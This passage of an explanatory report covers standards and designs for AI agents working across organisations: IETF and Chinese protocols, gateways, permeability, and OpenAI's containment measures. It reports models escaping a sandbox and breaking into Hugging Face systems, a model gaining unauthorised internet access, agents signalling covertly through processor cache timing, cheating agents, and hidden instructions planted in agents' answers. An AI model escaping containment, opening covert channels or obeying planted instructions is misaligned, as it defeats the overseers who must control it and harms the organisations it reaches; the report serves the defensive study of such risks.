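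A proposed IETF working group called agentproto would take on part of what is missing. Dave Raggett, of the web standards body W3C, summarised an early plan with three products: a framework document, a protocol for sessions, and a protocol for collaboration between agents, probably based on A2A. By July, the organisers' IETF slides listed only the session protocol and the framework. The organisers left identity, authorization and discovery to other groups.

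The session protocol would operate between A2A or MCP and the transport protocols beneath them. In the proposal's business trip example, a user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies while other work continues.

About 200 people answered most of the questions put to the meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The draft minutes record these results, which are not binding:

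| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people therefore wanted the group but not its proposed scope. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, warned against confusing "correct" with "complete", and the objectors did want different changes. Altanai Bisht wanted the group to help applications detect misuse, which the charter excluded. Brian Trammell wanted it to find the smallest set of basic functions that agents need. Ted Hardie thought "session" was the wrong idea altogether, and that the real task was to pass context between several parties across trust boundaries.

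Others doubted that anyone needed a new layer. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was removing sessions, and Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has a shared context identifier. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A would rebuild their systems on top of an IETF protocol. Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization information agents would pass along is very complicated, and that nobody has shown it can be handled safely. Farrell suggested waiting for a working example and then filling the gaps.

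Farrell's objection is hard to answer while the main designs for delegation across companies are still drafts. But if the IETF waits, companies will go on building custom connections and will later have a reason to keep them. Few people are willing to implement the protocols, which is perhaps a worse sign for the group than the vote on scope.

In July, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page still listed the group as "not chartered yet". The IETF has meanwhile approved DAWN, a narrower group for finding agents. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers discovery on a local network, inside an organisation, and between cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and evaluating trust. This scope suits closed systems and federations, but does not address the hardest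 parts of open contact.

### China's interconnection standard

China has taken a more centralised approach. On 26 June 2026 its standards authority announced seven guidance documents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, which introduce a domestic set of Agent Interconnection Protocols. *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026) lists their subjects as overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another, interact and call tools. The IETF divides roughly the same subjects among several groups.

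Zhu Meina, an official at the authority, gave three reasons: isolated groups of agents, weak traceability and identity management, and the high cost of innovation. Her comments appear in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC adds that China is filling a gap left by the lack of international agreement on agent identity. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, presents collaboration among huge numbers of agents on different platforms as a major trend.

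The documents have industrial support. Ma Aiping reports in *Science and Technology Daily* that a state standards institute drafted them with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, and that pilot users won approval in December 2025. The series is only guidance, but China's Standardization Administration (2026) has scheduled a mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agent applications.

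If Chinese companies adopt this protocol and most others use A2A, a firm that works with both will need two connections or a gateway that translates between them. Even if all 50 companies in the earlier example had to support both standards, they would need 100 connections, far fewer than 600. A gateway can convert messages between formats, but identity is harder to translate because somebody has to decide whether a Chinese identity code and a certificate issued elsewhere are equally good evidence of who runs an agent.

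### What a common protocol leaves hidden

Because A2A partners are opaque to each other by design, the firm can't check which model wrote the review comments or what else that model had read. If the firm asks two companies for independent reviews and both use the same model, it may get the same opinion from both.

Opacity also limits monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company looks for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning as well as its actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it writes that intention down. An agent's operator can often read this reasoning, but the firm on the other side of an A2A connection sees only the messages it receives.

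Scopes also cause trouble between organisations, because the same name can mean different things. Suppose the firm grants "draft.read" to allow access to the current version only. A partner's document system may interpret that scope as also covering earlier versions and deleted comments, even though the token is genuine and neither side has made a technical mistake. The two companies have to agree on definitions and test them with a few requests that one side thinks the other should refuse.

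Permissions may also have to expand in some ways while narrowing in others. The reviewing agent needs its own company's tax database, which the firm can't access and so can't grant access to. Justin Richer similarly observed at the IETF meeting that attenuation across a boundary is often an expansion of rights within a limited scope. The subset rule still works for the firm's documents, but it doesn't cover everything the reviewing agent can do. An agent with access to both companies' data can also mix up the two.

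Finally, faults spread through connections. An outage at one reviewing company delays every customer's report, and an agent that copies a bad example can set one for others, as cheating agents did in Vaid's experiments. The number of companies exposed to a fault grows quickly with each step. If every company has 10 partners, with no overlap, 100 other companies are within two steps of the firm, though it chose only 10 of them.

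### Permeability

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, imagine linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, which they call a sandbox economy. They describe its boundary in terms of permeability, the extent to which events inside the sandbox and events outside it can affect each other.

Tomašev and colleagues treat an agent economy's permeability as separate from how the economy began. People could build one deliberately, for example to run safe experiments, or one could grow out of many separate decisions to use agents. The researchers think the world is heading toward a vast and highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned.

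Their main worry is that a crisis among agents could spread to everyone else. They compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden fall in the stock market. They also expect inequality to grow, because in early studies more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users.

They say sealing the sandbox completely "would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. They recommend designing the boundary in advance, because agents act too fast for people to supervise each decision. The measures they discuss include partly isolated markets, laws and technical oversight, and special currencies for agents, with some human supervision of exchanges into ordinary money. They expect how open the boundary should be to depend on the sector, so agents for high-risk work may first have to pass tests in a sealed environment.

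The comparison with financial markets is limited because prices can collapse when each sale prompts further sales, and a report review has no such loop. But a firm could use the currency idea on a small scale by giving its agents prepaid credits for outside reviews. A fault could then use up the credits without drawing on the firm's bank account.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single actor controls permeability. If the firm refuses to deal with unknown agents but its reviewing company accepts them, text from those agents can still reach the firm through the review comments. The firm can ask the reviewing company to be stricter, but that company may lose business by agreeing. Many companies would therefore have to act together to change the permeability of the whole economy.

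### Gateways as points of control

A gateway gives a firm some of the benefits of outside contact while keeping the rules in one place. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suites Architecture*, describe one such design, the Multi-Agent Collaboration Protocol (MACP). It has a management centre, which checks identities and issues credentials, and gateways to which agents connect. An agent joins as follows:

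1. It sends its gateway its identity information and a description of what it can do.
2. The gateway passes the identity information to the management centre.
3. The centre authenticates the agent, decides what it may do, and returns a credential and any limits.
4. The gateway gives the agent a unique identity code and adds its abilities to a directory.
5. The gateways exchange summaries of their directories, leaving out sensitive details.

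When the firm's agent needs a reviewer, it asks its gateway for an agent with the right abilities. The gateway searches its directory and returns one or more candidates, which it may rank by fit, workload, network conditions, trust relationships or its operator's policies.

This gives an administrator one obvious place to exclude an agent, but the gateway can fail. If it is unavailable 0.1% of the time, its agents can't find new partners for almost nine hours a year. Two such gateways that fail independently would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. MACP allows several management centres, each responsible for some of the agents, so the failure of one need not stop every agent. But changes take time to reach all the gateways' directories, so one gateway may keep recommending an agent for a while after another has removed it.

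A minimal gateway doesn't limit the operator's power. A company that runs the gateway and also sells reviews could rank its own reviewing agent first or delay a competitor's registration, and customers might never notice. Li and colleagues leave the details of how a gateway interprets requests and makes its choices to further work. Published admission rules and a stated reason for each ranking would make favouritism easier to detect. The IETF has a related concern about proving the identity of automated visitors to websites. In its *WG Action* notice forming the Web Bot Auth group, it told the group to avoid architectural bottlenecks and to address the effects on the openness of the web.

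Fewer messages may also pass through a gateway than a firm expects. In MACP's basic architecture, the gateway introduces the agents, which then talk to each other directly over A2A, so the draft and the comments need not pass through it. A firm that wants its gateway to catch confidential figures has to send these messages through it too. If someone else runs the gateway, that operator then has access to the messages. Li and colleagues also warn that a registered agent still needs to be authenticated and authorized during later work.

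### OpenAI's containment after its autumn pause

Keeping agents inside a system takes a lot of work, as two incidents at OpenAI show. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an internal model used a misconfigured internet address service to get limited access to the live internet during training, as Lowyat.NET reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

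OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. The company says sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Agents may communicate only with authorised agents. They practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

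OpenAI can also stop a job centrally, through a service called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identifier, and every job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the job is safe. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After an order to stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which comes from stored answers that help the system handle the number of requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, no job gets any output.

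If each agent makes one request a minute, the 111 agents from the earlier revocation example could make about 65 more requests in 35 seconds, compared with up to 555 under five-minute tokens. But a program an agent has already started could keep running after the model stops, unless another control ends it. The method also depends on OpenAI running the models itself. The report firm could revoke an outside reviewer's access, but it couldn't switch off the reviewer's model.

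Even in these environments, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication after the Hugging Face incident. Its own test agents then found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents also found a way to signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and added monitoring for attempts at collaboration between agents, because it no longer relies on sandboxing alone.

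Containment on this scale is expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that its stricter environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating the data centres from the internet would require stationing research teams there, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

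The models also lose contact with anything that changes or responds. Items on a stored shop page can't sell out, and a company represented only by stored data can't reject an offer or try to deceive the agent. The researchers can simulate such behaviour, but only if they think of it first. OpenAI accepts this loss during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and says that most evaluations don't need the live internet. It gives models wider access later, first to its own employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

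### Openness by task and by risk

A firm can apply the same idea to its tasks and choose a different boundary for each. For the reporting firm, the choices might look like this:

| Task | Worst likely result | Outside agents allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a public exchange rate | A wrong figure | Any, if a second source agrees |
| Check formulas in a table without names | Wrong comments and a small disclosure | Any with an operator the firm can identify |
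| Review the confidential draft | A damaging leak | Named companies under contract |
| Analyse payroll records | A serious leak that nobody can undo | None |

How open a system should be depends on what an outside agent could learn or change, and on whether the firm could repair the damage. The firm can correct a wrong exchange rate before the report goes out, but it can't take back a payroll file once an outside agent has read it.

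The firm also has to keep the tasks apart. If an agent asks an outside agent for an exchange rate in the morning and analyses the payroll in the afternoon, it may still have an instruction hidden in the outside agent's answer in its memory. The two tasks therefore need separate agents, with no way for information to pass between them.

An agent seeking outside help shouldn't be the only one to decide which row its task belongs in, because it might describe a confidential draft as "a table without names". Fixed rules based on where the data came from are safer, and a task that fitted no row would get no outside contact.

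A new partner can earn wider access in steps. The firm could start with an invented draft that contains known mistakes and an email address the firm uses nowhere else. It could judge the reviewer by how many of the mistakes it finds, and mail to that address would be strong evidence of a leak. If all went well, the firm could send a real table next, then a full draft. A dishonest partner could behave well until the real draft arrived, and an honest one could change its model. The firm should therefore repeat the test occasionally and still limit what each review can expose.

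It also needs to be able to narrow access again. If a fault spreads among outside reviewers, the firm may want to block all of them within minutes and still deliver the report by 17:00. That requires its own reviewer, even a weaker one, and a mail service that doesn't depend on the blocked connections. Running the task this way once a month would test the fallback before the firm needs it.
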